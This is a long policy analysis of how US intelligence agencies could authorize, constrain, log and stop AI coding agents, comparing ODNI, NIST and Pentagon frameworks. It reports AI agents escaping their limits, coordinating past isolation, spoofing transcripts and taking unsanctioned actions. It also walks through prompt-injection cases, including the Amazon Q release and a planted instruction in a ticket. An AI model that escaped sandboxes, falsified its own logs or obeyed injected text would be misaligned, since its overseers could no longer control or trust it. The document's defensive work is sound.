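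An authorizing official, normally the agency's chief information officer, decides whether a system may operate, may operate under conditions, or may not operate. The official appoints an assessor, who examines the system's security and privacy protections but cannot make the decision. The official then weighs the assessor's findings against the mission, cost, civil liberties and other concerns. The reasons for the decision must be in writing, along with any conditions or limits.

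Only a government employee can be an authorizing official, so a contractor that supplies and runs a coding agent cannot also approve it. The official can appoint a deputy to decide, but only for systems where a breach would have at most a moderate impact.

ODNI counts software, which clearly includes coding agents, as an "item of IT" and requires agencies to assess and authorize every such item they put into service after October 2024. An agency therefore can't add a coding agent to an approved system and assume the earlier approval covers it. Officials must also approve a system separately at each classification level and in each environment. Approval of Bruhn's workspace template on a Secret network would not carry over to a Top Secret network, even if the template works identically on both.

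Two of ODNI's general requirements suit agents well. Agencies must monitor their systems continuously. They must also follow "zero trust" principles, which means verifying each request even if it comes from inside the network, as requests from an agent with a valid account do.

The directive's rules on identity need more interpretation. Some systems admit users from outside the agency that owns them, and ODNI recognises that these users may include a "non-person entity". Where these systems keep records that identify users, the assessor must check with insider-threat staff that the records would support an investigation. But ODNI does not explain whom a record should name when an agent acts for a developer. If the agent works through the developer's account, the log may show one name for both, so an investigator could not tell which of them opened a file.

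ICD 503 may also change. ODNI's archived list of directives has a notice that officials are reviewing IC policies for compliance with "Executive direction". The list still uses ICD 503's 2015 title, so it would be a poor place to check for revisions.

### The SP 800-53 control catalogue

ICD 503 sets out how to approve a system but does not list the protections it needs. For most federal systems, that list comes from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are measures such as recording certain events or limiting what an account can do. NIST provides starting sets of controls, called baselines, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact, and agencies adjust them to their circumstances.

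CNSS tells agencies how to choose controls for national security systems, for which NSPM-12 makes NIST's standards the default minimum. ICD 503 is now less closely tied to the catalogue. The 2015 version, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Technology Systems Security Risk Management*, stated that the IC's standards "may include" those of NIST and CNSS. The 2024 version mentions neither and directs the IC's chief information officer to establish a framework that follows current best practices.

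Several controls apply to a coding agent with little interpretation. For the agent that repairs the shipping records program, they would work roughly as follows:

- Least privilege (AC-6): the agent can reach that program's code repository and no others.
- Event logging (AU-2): the agency decides which of the agent's actions to record, such as opening files and running commands.
- Change control and impact analysis (CM-3 and CM-4): staff work out how a change to the agent would affect security before they make it.
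- Continuous monitoring (CA-7): staff keep checking that the protections still work.
- Provenance (SR-4): the agency keeps a record of where the agent and its packages came from.

All of these appear in NIST (2026), a draft outline on applying the catalogue to predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will fail. Its advice on least privilege covers the access rights of "users, services, models, and pipelines". An agency could apply this to coding agents by giving each agent its own access rights instead of letting it use the developer's.

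Other controls fit coding agents badly. One restricts a system's input to trusted sources and approved formats. That is reasonable for a payroll system, but an agent testing a tool that sorts intercepted emails has to read text from untrusted sources.

Least privilege is also limited because it controls which actions an agent can take, but not which of those it chooses. An agent with permission to edit a login function can weaken it without breaking any access rule.

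NIST has treated the fit as an open question. In January 2026, it asked the public about "possible gaps in existing cybersecurity approaches" for agents (*CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*). Comments closed on 9 March and will inform voluntary guidelines.

### Secure development practices

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, Special Publication 800-218, recommends that organisations that make software prepare their staff and tools, protect code from tampering, check it for flaws before release, and respond to vulnerabilities found later. It contains no approval process. But the Department of War requires Pentagon teams to follow Executive Order 14028 and the associated NIST standards, including this framework.

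The practices suit the code an agent writes, since a reviewer can look for the same flaws whoever wrote it, but they suit the agent less well. The framework treats a development tool as something a team selects, configures and keeps up to date. A compiler only turns source code into a working program, but an agent that writes code may also decide to install a package or rewrite a test that its change has failed.

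The framework's AI companion, SP 800-218A, mainly concerns how to build AI models safely. NIST titled it *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, but the Pentagon's guidance on agents lists it as "Recommendations for Mitigating the Risk of AI Code Generation", which makes it sound like a guide to AI-written code. The document treats human-written and AI-generated source code alike, because NIST assumes that developers should check all code before using it. It would help an agency question a supplier about how it trained and protected a model, but it would help much less with deciding which commands an agent may run.

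### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53 to agents through overlays, which are sets of controls that experts select and adjust for a particular kind of system. It proposed one for single agents and another for several agents working together. The single-agent overlay would cover coding assistants that can act on their own, according to Digital Health Insights, a health technology site.

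In its January outline, NIST planned to cover agents last, after predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers, in that order. It intended to publish the first two drafts, an overview and the predictive AI overlay, by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

That schedule appears to have slipped. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 on its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The page still offered the January outline for predictive AI and showed no draft for agents. An agency that held off for the finished agent overlays could be waiting until late 2027 or later.

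An agency could not safely use the predictive AI overlay for coding agents in the meantime. The outline's list of candidate controls, which NIST describes as incomplete, contains none from the catalogue's identification and authentication family. That is understandable for a model that forecasts machine failures, but a coding agent has to log in to code repositories and other systems. NIST also assumes that the organisation has already applied the moderate-impact baseline, which may be too weak for a Top Secret network. NIST asked reviewers about that assumption and intends to revisit it.

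Even a finished overlay would be optional, as NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they find relevant. The overlay would bind intelligence agencies only if CNSS, ODNI or an agency head adopted it.

NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on how organisations might identify software and AI agents and control their access. A concept paper proposes a project and asks for comments, so it contains no requirements for an assessor to enforce.

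The most recent document is a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November for comment until 18 December. It would help an agency and its suppliers use the same terms for attacks such as prompt injection. It is a reference for people who write standards, not a list of requirements.

### The Pentagon's software instruction

Of these frameworks, only the Pentagon's *Accelerated Mission Software* is both binding and specific about AI-generated code. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, approved it on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September.

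Under the instruction, the Department of War holds developers and their teams fully accountable for the security, function and integrity of code they generate or change with AI. Each component (an organisation within the department) must have a risk-based review process. At a minimum, a human must approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions.

AI-generated code, including scripts and automated tests, must be treated as "unverified input" and given the same or similar checks as human-written code. Before anyone adds it to a codebase, reviewers must check it for vulnerabilities, safety problems, logical errors, subtle bugs, copyright and licence problems, and badly implemented security controls.

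Non-public documents and code may go only into approved AI on the department's own systems. For the department's proprietary software, the AI supplier must also guarantee by contract that it will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train outside models. The service must let designated officials audit and monitor its use.

Besides models and versions, teams must record the significant datasets they used to generate or test software. For each "AI-enabled capability", they must set performance benchmarks, confirm that the results are satisfactory before deployment, and keep monitoring the results once it is in use. Development teams need training in common flaws in AI-generated code.

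These rules leave two important matters to interpretation. The first is which functions are critical to security or safety, since the instruction does not define the phrase. Code that checks passwords surely qualifies. Correcting a date in shipping records might not, unless another program uses the date to warn ships of a danger. The second is who reviews a change that is not critical. The instruction requires a review but does not say a person must do it, so a component could rely on automated checks if it used the same or similar checks for code written by people.

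The instruction does not mention AI agents, so it has no specific rule on which account an agent should use, which commands it may run or when it must stop. The general requirements for authentication, least privilege and secure logging still apply to agents, because the department's definition of covered software includes any software it operates.

The test for approved AI services may also have a gap. Their developers must have followed the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which the Pentagon's guidance on agents describes as addressing the "assistant-only model category". If that is accurate, a coding agent could meet the requirements for an assistant without anyone examining the commands it can run.

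### What the instruction exempts for the IC

The instruction's text shows that intelligence code is not exempt from the AI rules, which MeriTalk's summary left unclear. The exemption is from a December 2024 law, the Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act, which requires agencies to share custom code with one another. The Department of War exempts code from that law if the code's existence is classified, if it is primarily for national security systems, or if an IC element uses it.

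The section on AI has no such exemption. An NSA team that asked an agent to change how a program checks passwords would still have to record the model and have a person approve the change.

The instruction does not alter the Director of National Intelligence's authority or existing policies on protecting IC systems, so ICD 503 still governs how DIA authorizes a system on its Top Secret network. It also requires the Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security to set policy for applying the instruction to the Pentagon's intelligence organisations and to special access programs. That policy could determine which intelligence software counts as critical.

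The instruction does not cover research and prototype software funded from certain research budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Components can also request an exception.

The instruction covers the nine IC elements in the Defense Department. It also applies to the Coast Guard "at all times", so it should cover Coast Guard Intelligence, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The instruction does not cover the CIA or the seven remaining elements.

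### The code.mil guidance

The Pentagon's fullest public advice on coding agents is the Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, which a working group published on code.mil, a website for military software developers. It is guidance, so teams may depart from it. It ranks what an agent may do on a particular task from 0 to 5:

| Level | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Give advice |
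| 1 | Draft code that a person applies |
| 2 | Propose a complete change and a test plan |
| 3 | Run commands in a restricted environment |
| 4 | Open a pull request but not merge it |
| 5 | Merge or deploy changes by itself |

The working group recommends levels 1 and 2 for general use. It advises against level 5 in most environments and would require formal approval from senior leaders to use it. Teams that work above Impact Level 2, the Pentagon's rating for public and low-sensitivity information in the cloud, should use only levels 0 and 1 until they have tested their safeguards on their own kinds of data.

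On a classified network, that starting point permits only an assistant. An agent that repairs the shipping records program, runs the tests and opens a pull request would need levels 3 and 4. The instruction sets no such limit, so a Pentagon intelligence agency could follow the binding rules and still go well beyond the cautious advice.

The guidance also covers permissions and records in more detail than the instruction does. It recommends that teams give agents narrow access, as they would any automated account, and review that access regularly. In multi-agent systems, teams should log every action, tool use and new sub-agent, along with the goal behind each. They should also decide which approvals need a government employee and which a contractor can give. A companion guide, the Department of War's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, recommends being able to return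 to an earlier version of a model and blocking unauthorized models.

One weakness is that the working group relies heavily on written instructions to the agent, such as its example that the agent "must not" output network addresses. Precise wording may help, but a model can still violate the instructions. The working group partly addresses this by also recommending automated scans and human approval.

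The guidance may soon change. The working group considers its six levels suitable for use but has them "under active review", partly because they may not suit agents that work unattended. A May 2026 copy of the guidance cites what appears to be a draft of the September instruction. According to that copy, the draft called for records of models, training data and "behavioral definitions", the files that tell an agent how to act. The final instruction requires records of models, versions and significant datasets but does not mention those files. Two agents with the same model but different behavioral definitions could therefore have identical official records.

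### One agent, two later changes

Suppose an agency approves a coding agent for a Secret network in March. The agent uses one supplier's model and can edit one code repository. In June, the agency replaces the model with the supplier's new version. In July, it connects the agent to a ticketing system, where the agent can read fault reports and post replies.

The new model doesn't change the agent's permissions but may change how the agent uses them, which staff can't judge from a product description. In AISI's July tests, two of the seven models accounted for every unsanctioned action. The new connection is easier to assess from a written description. It lets the agent write to another system, and it lets anyone who can file a ticket give the agent text to read.

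Under ICD 503, the June model arguably needs its own assessment and authorization because it is new software that the agency is putting into service. But the same reading would cover every update to the tool around the model, and Claude Code alone receives several updates a week, according to War on the Rocks. No authorizing official could consider each one carefully. ODNI does not list the changes that require a new decision, so whether the June model needs one depends largely on the conditions the official set in March. If the authorization named a particular model, the agency would need a new one for the June model, but if it covered "a coding agent", staff might reasonably think the existing authorization was enough.

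ICD 503 also leaves it unclear whether the July connection to the ticketing system required a change to the agent's own authorization. If another agency runs the ticketing system, both systems must be authorized and the connection must meet IC standards, which may require a separate security agreement. Meeting those requirements would not resolve the question about the agent's authorization.

Under SP 800-53, staff should analyse the effect of both changes before making them. They would then report any significant new risk to the authorizing official. Neither change automatically requires a new authorization. The Secure Software Development Framework doesn't require one either, because it has no authorization process. NIST's agent overlays do not yet exist.

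The Pentagon's instruction is clearer about what to record than about what to approve. A team would have to record the June model's version and, if the agent counts as an AI-enabled capability, confirm that the new model met the performance benchmarks. The instruction doesn't specify whether approval of an AI service covers its later models, and it has no rule on connecting an agent to a new tool.

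The code.mil guidance gives the firmest answer for July. It requires pipeline steps and the files that define an agent's behaviour to fit within the system's authorized boundary or trigger a formal update to the authorization. A link to a ticketing system outside that boundary would probably need an update. The guidance also requires authorization for AI tools, but does not specify whether an approved tool counts as new when its model is replaced.

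An authorizing official could prevent most of this uncertainty by writing the answers into the March decision. Sensible conditions would require staff to repeat the agent's tests before using a new model, and would require a new decision before the agent could write to another system or read text from people outside the project. Routine updates to the tool could go ahead after automated checks.

Even routine updates need those checks. In July 2025, according to War on the Rocks, an attacker inserted text into the official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding tool, instructing its AI to wipe users' computers and delete their cloud resources. The release was public for two days, and the tool's extension had more than 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error in the attacker's code prevented damage. Staff could run the checks each time they bring an update onto an air-gapped network.

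The Pentagon also wants its components to use continuous authorization, in which fresh evidence from tests and monitoring supports the official's decision as the software changes. This could let an agency accept small changes quickly. For a new model, the evidence would have to include tests of how the agent behaves, because a scan of the surrounding software would not show that the model had become more likely to go beyond its task.

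### Incident reporting and the overall comparison

Suppose the June model then edits a second repository that nobody asked it to touch. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) would call this a "control incident" if the action was significant and broke a limit the operator had set, even implicitly. The practices include keeping evidence, strengthening containment before restarting the agent, and notifying the government. They are voluntary and may apply to organisations that use advanced agents as well as to developers.

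An intelligence agency is already part of the government, so it would need to know which office to notify. ODNI's *Integrated Defense of the Intelligence Community Information Environment* (ICD 502, 2011) covers how agencies respond to threats across IC systems, but long predates coding agents. In the Pentagon, Cyber Command sets the general requirements for reporting incidents. The reporting standards due under NSPM-12 may clarify the duty to report.

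The table compares the published frameworks. It omits NIST's agent overlays because there is no draft to compare.

| Framework | Agent identity | Permissions | Logging | Code review | Model changes | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI's ICD 503 | Recognises non-person users, but has no rule for agents | Zero trust | Continuous monitoring | No specific rule | New software needs authorization; no list of changes that do | Response falls under ICD 502 |
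| SP 800-53 | General account controls, which need adapting | Least privilege | Agency chooses which events to record | General testing controls | Change control and impact analysis | General controls |
| SP 800-218 and 800-218A | No specific rule | Limits access to code | Records from development tools | Applies to all code | Advice mainly for model builders | Covers vulnerabilities |
| Department of War instruction | No specific rule | General least-privilege rule | AI services must allow auditing | Required for all AI code; a person approves critical changes | Record the version; benchmarks may apply | General Cyber Command rules |
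| Department of War guidance on code.mil | A written role for each agent | Levels 0 to 5 for each task | Audit trail of agent actions | A person approves work before production | Unclear whether a new model needs authorization | Teams count unusual behaviour |

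## What controls would the agencies have to build?

The published frameworks require limited permissions, logs and code review, but each agency has to build the mechanisms itself. For coding agents, it would need eight controls: a separate identity for each agent, short-lived permissions, sandboxes, a store of vetted software packages, a gateway for model and tool calls, logs that agents can't alter, provenance records for AI-written code, and a way to stop agents quickly. No intelligence agency appears to have published its design for these controls. The public descriptions come from government guidance and from companies that sell security products.

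The repair to the shipping records program shows how the controls would work together. Suppose the program runs on a Secret network, and a developer there has a ticket about the records it drops.

### Identity and permissions

When the developer assigns the ticket, the agency's identity system creates an account for the agent, separate from hers, that names her as the responsible person. Other systems log the agent's actions under its own name, and security staff can disable its account without locking her out. If a session starts on a schedule, the account still has to name a person, such as the head of the team that owns the program.

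In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends keeping a list of every agent, with its owner, access and underlying model. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, would also list the keys, service accounts and "delegation tokens" that let one system act for another.

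A separate identity does not by itself restrict what the agent can do. It also stops being useful if the agent finds the developer's saved password and logs in as her. Sub-agents need their own accounts too. If the agent creates three sub-agents that share its account, the log will record the work of all four under the same name.

The agent's permissions come from a token, a small piece of data that the code store accepts as proof of what the holder may do. For the date repair, the token might let the agent read one repository and write to one new branch for two hours. The service that issues the token should grant only what both the task and the developer's own approvals allow. This limits the damage from a mistaken command or a hidden instruction, and a stolen token soon expires.

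Keys that last for months are riskier. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays a sponsored article by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. It describes an October 2026 leak at OpenCode, a coding-tool company, that exposed keys customers had stored with its hosted service. The leak affected 1.4% of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Customers could cancel a key only with the company that issued it, and might not know that it had leaked.

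An agent with a two-hour token can still damage the code it is supposed to repair. The time limit also gives little protection if the agency renews tokens automatically during long tasks. Before each renewal, the service should check that the ticket is still open and that the session has not set off an alarm.

### The sandbox, the package store and the gateway

The agent works in a sandbox that the agency's platform creates for the task and deletes afterwards. The sandbox contains a copy of the repository and the test tools, but not the developer's other files, so a mistaken deletion destroys only a copy. Deleting the sandbox also removes any program the agent left behind to restart itself, unless the agent saved it outside the sandbox.

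NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure of this kind and recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels. The limit on communication is meant to prevent the kind of coordination that OpenAI's agents managed in July. Those agents also got past their isolation, so the agency's other controls should be designed to work even if the sandbox fails. A sandbox also doesn't protect against insecure code written by the agent, because that code leaves the sandbox in the pull request.

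The repair needs a date-handling package, which the agent can get only from the agency's internal store. Staff have scanned and tested each version there and recorded its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The sandbox checks that the package's hash matches the recorded one before installing it. If the agent requests a package the store doesn't have, the request fails and goes to a person. Staff need to vet tool extensions the same way, including any text that the model will read as instructions.

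The store prevents an agent from installing an unknown package in the middle of a task, but it doesn't protect the agency if inspectors miss well-hidden malicious code. Inspection also takes time, and an agent that can't get a package may write its own version. The agency then has to check new code instead of a widely used package.

The model runs elsewhere on the network, and the agent reaches it through a gateway. The gateway checks which agent sent the request, whether the agency has approved the model, and whether the model's system is allowed to receive material with the request's classification marking. It then records the request and the reply. Tool requests, such as a request to read a ticket, also go through the gateway, which blocks any destination not on its list.

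Bruhn's *Builders at the Frontline*, another sponsored article from Coder, would have the gateway also look for prompt injection, malicious code and leaking data, but gives no figures for how often such a gateway catches them. A list of permitted destinations is more dependable, because the gateway doesn't have to judge what text means. But if the ticketing system is on the list, the agent can still copy something it should not into a ticket. The gateway also has no record of commands that run entirely inside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs its own log.

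### Provenance and release

After its tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which its token does not allow it to merge. A colleague of the developer reviews the change. Her approval should apply only to the version she read, so that any later edit by the agent cancels it. Once she merges the change, the pipeline builds the program on machines the agent can't reach.

At this point the pipeline also writes a provenance record, which shows where the code came from. For the date repair, it would list the agent's identity, the model and its version, the template that created the workspace, the packages and their hashes, the test results and the reviewer. The pipeline digitally signs the record so staff can detect changes to it. Before release, the deployment system checks that the signature is valid and that the record matches the program.

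Provenance records are most useful when someone discovers a problem later. If researchers find that one version of a model often writes a particular flaw, the agency can list every change that version made. Georgia Tech's public tracker relies on marks that developers can remove, whereas an agency's pipeline can create the record itself. The record does not show that the code is safe, and it can become misleading if a developer copies the agent's code into another program by hand.

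### Stopping an agent

Isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that is connected to several tools and services. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised this problem and suggested designing containment around what an agent has permission to do, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

To stop the agent that is repairing the shipping records program, security staff would need to:

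- cancel its tokens, and make sure the code store rejects them immediately instead of waiting for them to expire
- close its route through the gateway
- block its pull requests from merging
- pause its sandbox and copy the contents before deleting it

The order of the last step matters because deleting a sandbox destroys evidence. Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue, who investigates staff use of unapproved AI tools, warns that some evidence exists only in a computer's memory, where any further use of the computer can overwrite it (Help Net Security, *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, 2026).

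Staff also need to decide how much to stop. Stopping a single session may be enough when an agent is confused, but a hidden instruction in a shared document could affect every agent that has read it. If staff can't tell how far a problem has spread, they may have to shut down everything. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, raises this risk in its work on AI incidents. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree in advance that covers what staff can isolate without breaking a live service, and the consequences of doing nothing.

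Some decisions to stop an agent have to be automatic. Workshop participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An automatic stop will sometimes be a false alarm, but with a coding agent this usually does little harm. If the agent was repairing a date error in a shipping records program, the repair is late but the program keeps running. Stopping the agent does not undo a bad change already in use, so the agency also needs to be able to quickly restore the previous version of the program.

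### Reconstructing a change six months later

Suppose the repair goes into use in March, and in September an analyst notices that the program has omitted every record from one port since March. The developer may have asked for the wrong thing, the agent may have made a mistake, or someone may have planted an instruction or a poisoned package. An investigator can't determine the cause by running the agent again, because the same request may produce different code, so she needs records of what happened in March.

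Every log entry should record the time from a trusted clock, the identity of the agent or person, the session number, and whether the system allowed the action. Entries for an agent's actions should also name the responsible person. The other details depend on the event.

| Event | What the entry must also contain | What it lets the investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The full ticket and attachments as the agent received them | What the developer asked for |
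| Session start | Model version, template version, standing instructions, permissions and their expiry | What the agent could do |
| File read | Repository, file name, version and classification marking | What information the agent had |
| Model call | The complete text sent and returned | Where an idea first appeared |
| Command | The exact command, its output, and any refusal | What the agent did or tried to do |
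| Package installed | Name, version, hash and the person who approved it | Whether the package was the approved one |
| Review and merge | Reviewer, the exact version reviewed and the version merged | Whether anyone edited the code after review |
| Build and release | Hashes of the source code and finished program, and where it was installed | Whether the running program came from this change |
| Stop | What triggered it, and which tokens staff cancelled | Whether the agent could still act afterwards |

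The investigator would trace the running program back to the build, the merged change and the session. She might find that a sample shipping record attached to the ticket had a free-text field containing an instruction for any AI system reading it to skip that port. The model call would show that the agent began excluding the port just after reading that instruction. If the log held only a link to the ticket, and someone had since replaced the attachment, she would probably blame the agent.

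The agent must not be able to change these entries. The code store, gateway and other systems should write their own logs and send them immediately to a separate server that the agent can't reach. TechRadar's contributor advises treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim, not evidence, which fits METR's discovery of spoofed transcripts at OpenAI. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the log server could still rewrite the whole chain, so the agency should regularly copy the latest hash to another system.

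Agencies would also have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents that come to light months later. TechRadar's contributor describes 90 days as a typical retention period, but AI companies have taken about that long or longer to discover or report some incidents. Anthropic did not detect a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google needed about four months to confirm one involving Gemini. An agency that deleted its logs after 90 days would have no logs from March to examine in September.

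The number of commands should not be an obstacle to logging them. Lebanon24 reports that BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests, or roughly ten commands per request. At that rate, a group whose agents made 100 changes a day, with one request for each, would record about 1,000 commands a day and 180,000 in six months. The text of the model calls would take up far more space. It would also contain classified code, so the log needs the same protection as the most sensitive file the agent read.

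Wityak has often found that organisations could not produce logs they believed they had, and that some had never recorded the events. An agency could check its logs by choosing a change from six months earlier and asking someone who did not work on it to reconstruct what happened.

### How much anyone has measured

Most claims that these controls work come without evidence. Bruhn and Weatherford recommend sandboxes, gateways and logs that cannot be altered, but give no failure rates. Measuring how well the controls work in use is difficult even for specialists. NIST held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after deployment, reviewed the research, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies (NIST, 2026).

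According to Lebanon24, one AI laboratory disclosed that agents broke out of their limits six times in 141,006 evaluations, or about once in every 23,500. The true rate may be higher, because the laboratory counted only the incidents it found. The rate also reflects both how the models behaved and how strong the controls were, so nobody could use it to work out how often a particular sandbox would fail.

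An agency could test its controls by giving agents tasks that the controls should block, such as opening a second repository, installing a package that is not in the store, or following a harmless instruction planted in a ticket. The agency would record how many attempts succeeded and how long it took to stop each session. It would need many attempts, because even if none of 100 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend using AI systems to attack the controls, but only where an action outside the test could not harm a critical system.

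### Rules in a workspace template

A workspace template is a file from which a platform builds workspaces. The template for the shipping records program might list the approved model, the repository, the package store, the permitted network destinations, the commands the agent may run and the server that receives its logs. Every agent on the program then starts with the same settings. If staff find a mistake, they correct it once in the template, though workspaces already running keep the old settings until the platform rebuilds or updates them.

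One wrong line in a template can give every agent that uses it access to the wrong repository, so a second person should review any changes. An agent must not be able to edit its own template. Other systems have to enforce some of the controls that a template requests. The code store still has to check the agent's token, and the gateway still has to block destinations that are not on the list.

Weatherford agrees with Bruhn that a workspace works identically on unclassified and classified networks, reasoning that the template contains the controls. Like Bruhn, he offers no test of this, and public sources describe few of the systems on classified networks. The same settings can have different effects when the systems around them differ, and at least four things are likely to differ between the two kinds of network.

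First, identity systems can differ between networks. Suppose the template allows members of a group called "shipping developers" to start an agent. The Secret network has its own directory of users, where that group may contain different people or may not exist. If the group were missing, a well-designed platform would refuse everyone. Some software does the opposite, as with the OpenClaw flaw that made an empty list admit everyone.

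Package sources differ too. The template may specify version 4.2 of the date package when the store on the isolated network has only 4.1. The platform then either fails to build the workspace or installs an older version that may have a known flaw.

Different networks may also have different models available. The template's limits on commands would still apply, but AISI's July tests suggest that some models may be more likely than others to look for ways around them. An agency would therefore have to test its template with each model it used.

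A template can send alerts to any network, but monitoring also needs staff to read them. The unclassified network may have security staff on duty all night, while a small compartment may have two people approved to see its alerts, both of whom go home at six. An alert that staff would act on within minutes on the unclassified network could wait until morning in the compartment.

Coder's claim is therefore plausible for settings that apply entirely inside the workspace, such as which folders the agent can open, but it is not safe to assume for the controls as a whole. Coder could support it by attempting the same forbidden actions on both kinds of network and publishing how many were blocked on each. Until then, an agency would have to run that comparison itself.

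### The ten incident practices

Some agents will get past the controls. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices for preparing for and responding to these cases. They define a control incident as an event in which an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise human oversight or the limits on its task. A near-miss is an event that presents a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but does not become one.

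Suppose the shipping agent finds an old password in a file and uses it to edit a second repository. If the edit was significant, that would be a control incident, even if it improved the code. If the password had expired and the attempt failed, it would probably be a near-miss. If a hidden instruction had prompted the edit, it could be only a cybersecurity incident. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information, so one event can be both.

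BeyondTrust's article objects that staff may not know which kind they are dealing with when an alarm goes off. The objection is fair, because the investigator in the example needed the full text of a model call to discover the hidden instruction. An agency should respond to both kinds in the same way and classify the event later.

The ten practices fall into five stages.

**Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** Operators should limit agents' access, restrict their network connections and give them clear instructions about the scope of the task. They should also prevent agents from copying a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) or running a model without monitoring. The second practice, which concerns people, includes severity scores for incidents, outside auditors and drills. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with the intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute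 role-playing exercise about a fictional AI system that fails.

**Detect (practices 3 and 4).** According to The National Law Review, operators should monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They can also plant "canaries", such as a false password that no legitimate task requires. Any use of the password reveals an agent operating outside its limits. Operators should also test the monitors, because an agent's output could contain an attack on the system that reads it.

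**Practices 5 and 6 cover the response to an incident.** Operators should save the evidence, including records of actions that the controls blocked. People should verify the important facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. Operators should stop the agents involved, pause similar ones, revoke any credentials the agents obtained and search for any backdoors they left. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices also call for shutdown policies that apply when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

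**Recover (practice 7).** Before restarting, operators should rebuild from verified copies and check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. They can replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Someone should then record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting. Operators should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, meet their legal duties to report, and share further details voluntarily with the NIST and NSA centres. They should inform the public where appropriate.

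### Guidance for laboratories, applied to agencies

According to The Vanguard USA, CISA meant the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, particularly agents that are not yet in use and have reduced safeguards. But one practice explicitly covers deployments, which organisations should start only after they have assessed the risk and senior leaders have accepted it.

Most of the technical practices carry over to an intelligence agency with little change. Limited access, monitored connections, protected logs, drills and checks before a restart are as useful for an agent that repairs software as for one in a test. Other practices need adapting:

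- An agency may not have the weights of a supplier's model, so it would need the supplier to preserve the exact version involved in an incident.
- An air-gapped network may have only one family of models, which would leave people to do the cross-checking alone.
- The advice on recovering safely during training matters only if the agency trains or fine-tunes a model.
- Classification will often prevent an agency from sharing transcripts with an outside company, even one whose software the agent damaged.

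Prompt injection is the largest gap for intelligence agencies. They are unusually exposed to it, but the definition of a control incident leaves it out. Some of the practices would still reduce the damage from a hidden instruction, since an access token with limited permissions blocks the same action whoever suggested it. An agency would need to add prompt injection to its own incident criteria and drills.

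The practices cover limiting access and cancelling credentials. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells security products, considers identity the strongest part of the practices, although they seldom use the word. TechRadar's contributor, whose company also sells security products, points out that the monitoring practice lists four layers but omits accounts and tokens, through which a deployed agent acts. An agency can fill that gap by also watching for unusual behaviour in each agent's account, such as a first attempt to open a different repository.

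NIST plans to update its general guidance on incident response and write more about autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk. It may also revise its advice on logs. Until then, the closest official guidance for deployed agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the NSA wrote with its allies. Its practices cover designing agents, operating them, and managing outside components, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026).

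That guidance is more cautious than the orders to adopt AI quickly. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the guidance recommends organisations ideally use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Very little code on a Secret or Top Secret network is non-sensitive. The date repair might count as low-risk, but the program it belongs to is classified, so on a strict reading the agency would have to give the job to a person.

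## How much of an agent's work can people review?

Permissions can limit what an agent does and logs can record it, but someone or something still has to check whether its code is right. Weatherford writes that developers estimate 42% of the code they commit is already AI-assisted, and that with this share rising, it is "impossible" for a person to review every line. He would rely on limits and monitoring instead.

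His argument holds only if agents greatly increase the amount of code, the number of reviewers doesn't keep up, and limits and monitoring catch what reviewers would have caught. The 42% figure doesn't establish any of these conditions. If AI helps write 42% of a team's code and the total stays the same, the team has no more to review than before. "AI-assisted" code also includes lines that a developer read before accepting.

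The third premise is wrong for many kinds of error, because blocking unauthorized access doesn't prevent them. Weatherford considers a platform that blocks such access more valuable than a senior engineer reviewing a pull request, because the platform works continuously. But an agent can swap the day and the month in a shipping record without accessing anything it shouldn't, and the log would show only a permitted edit to a permitted file.

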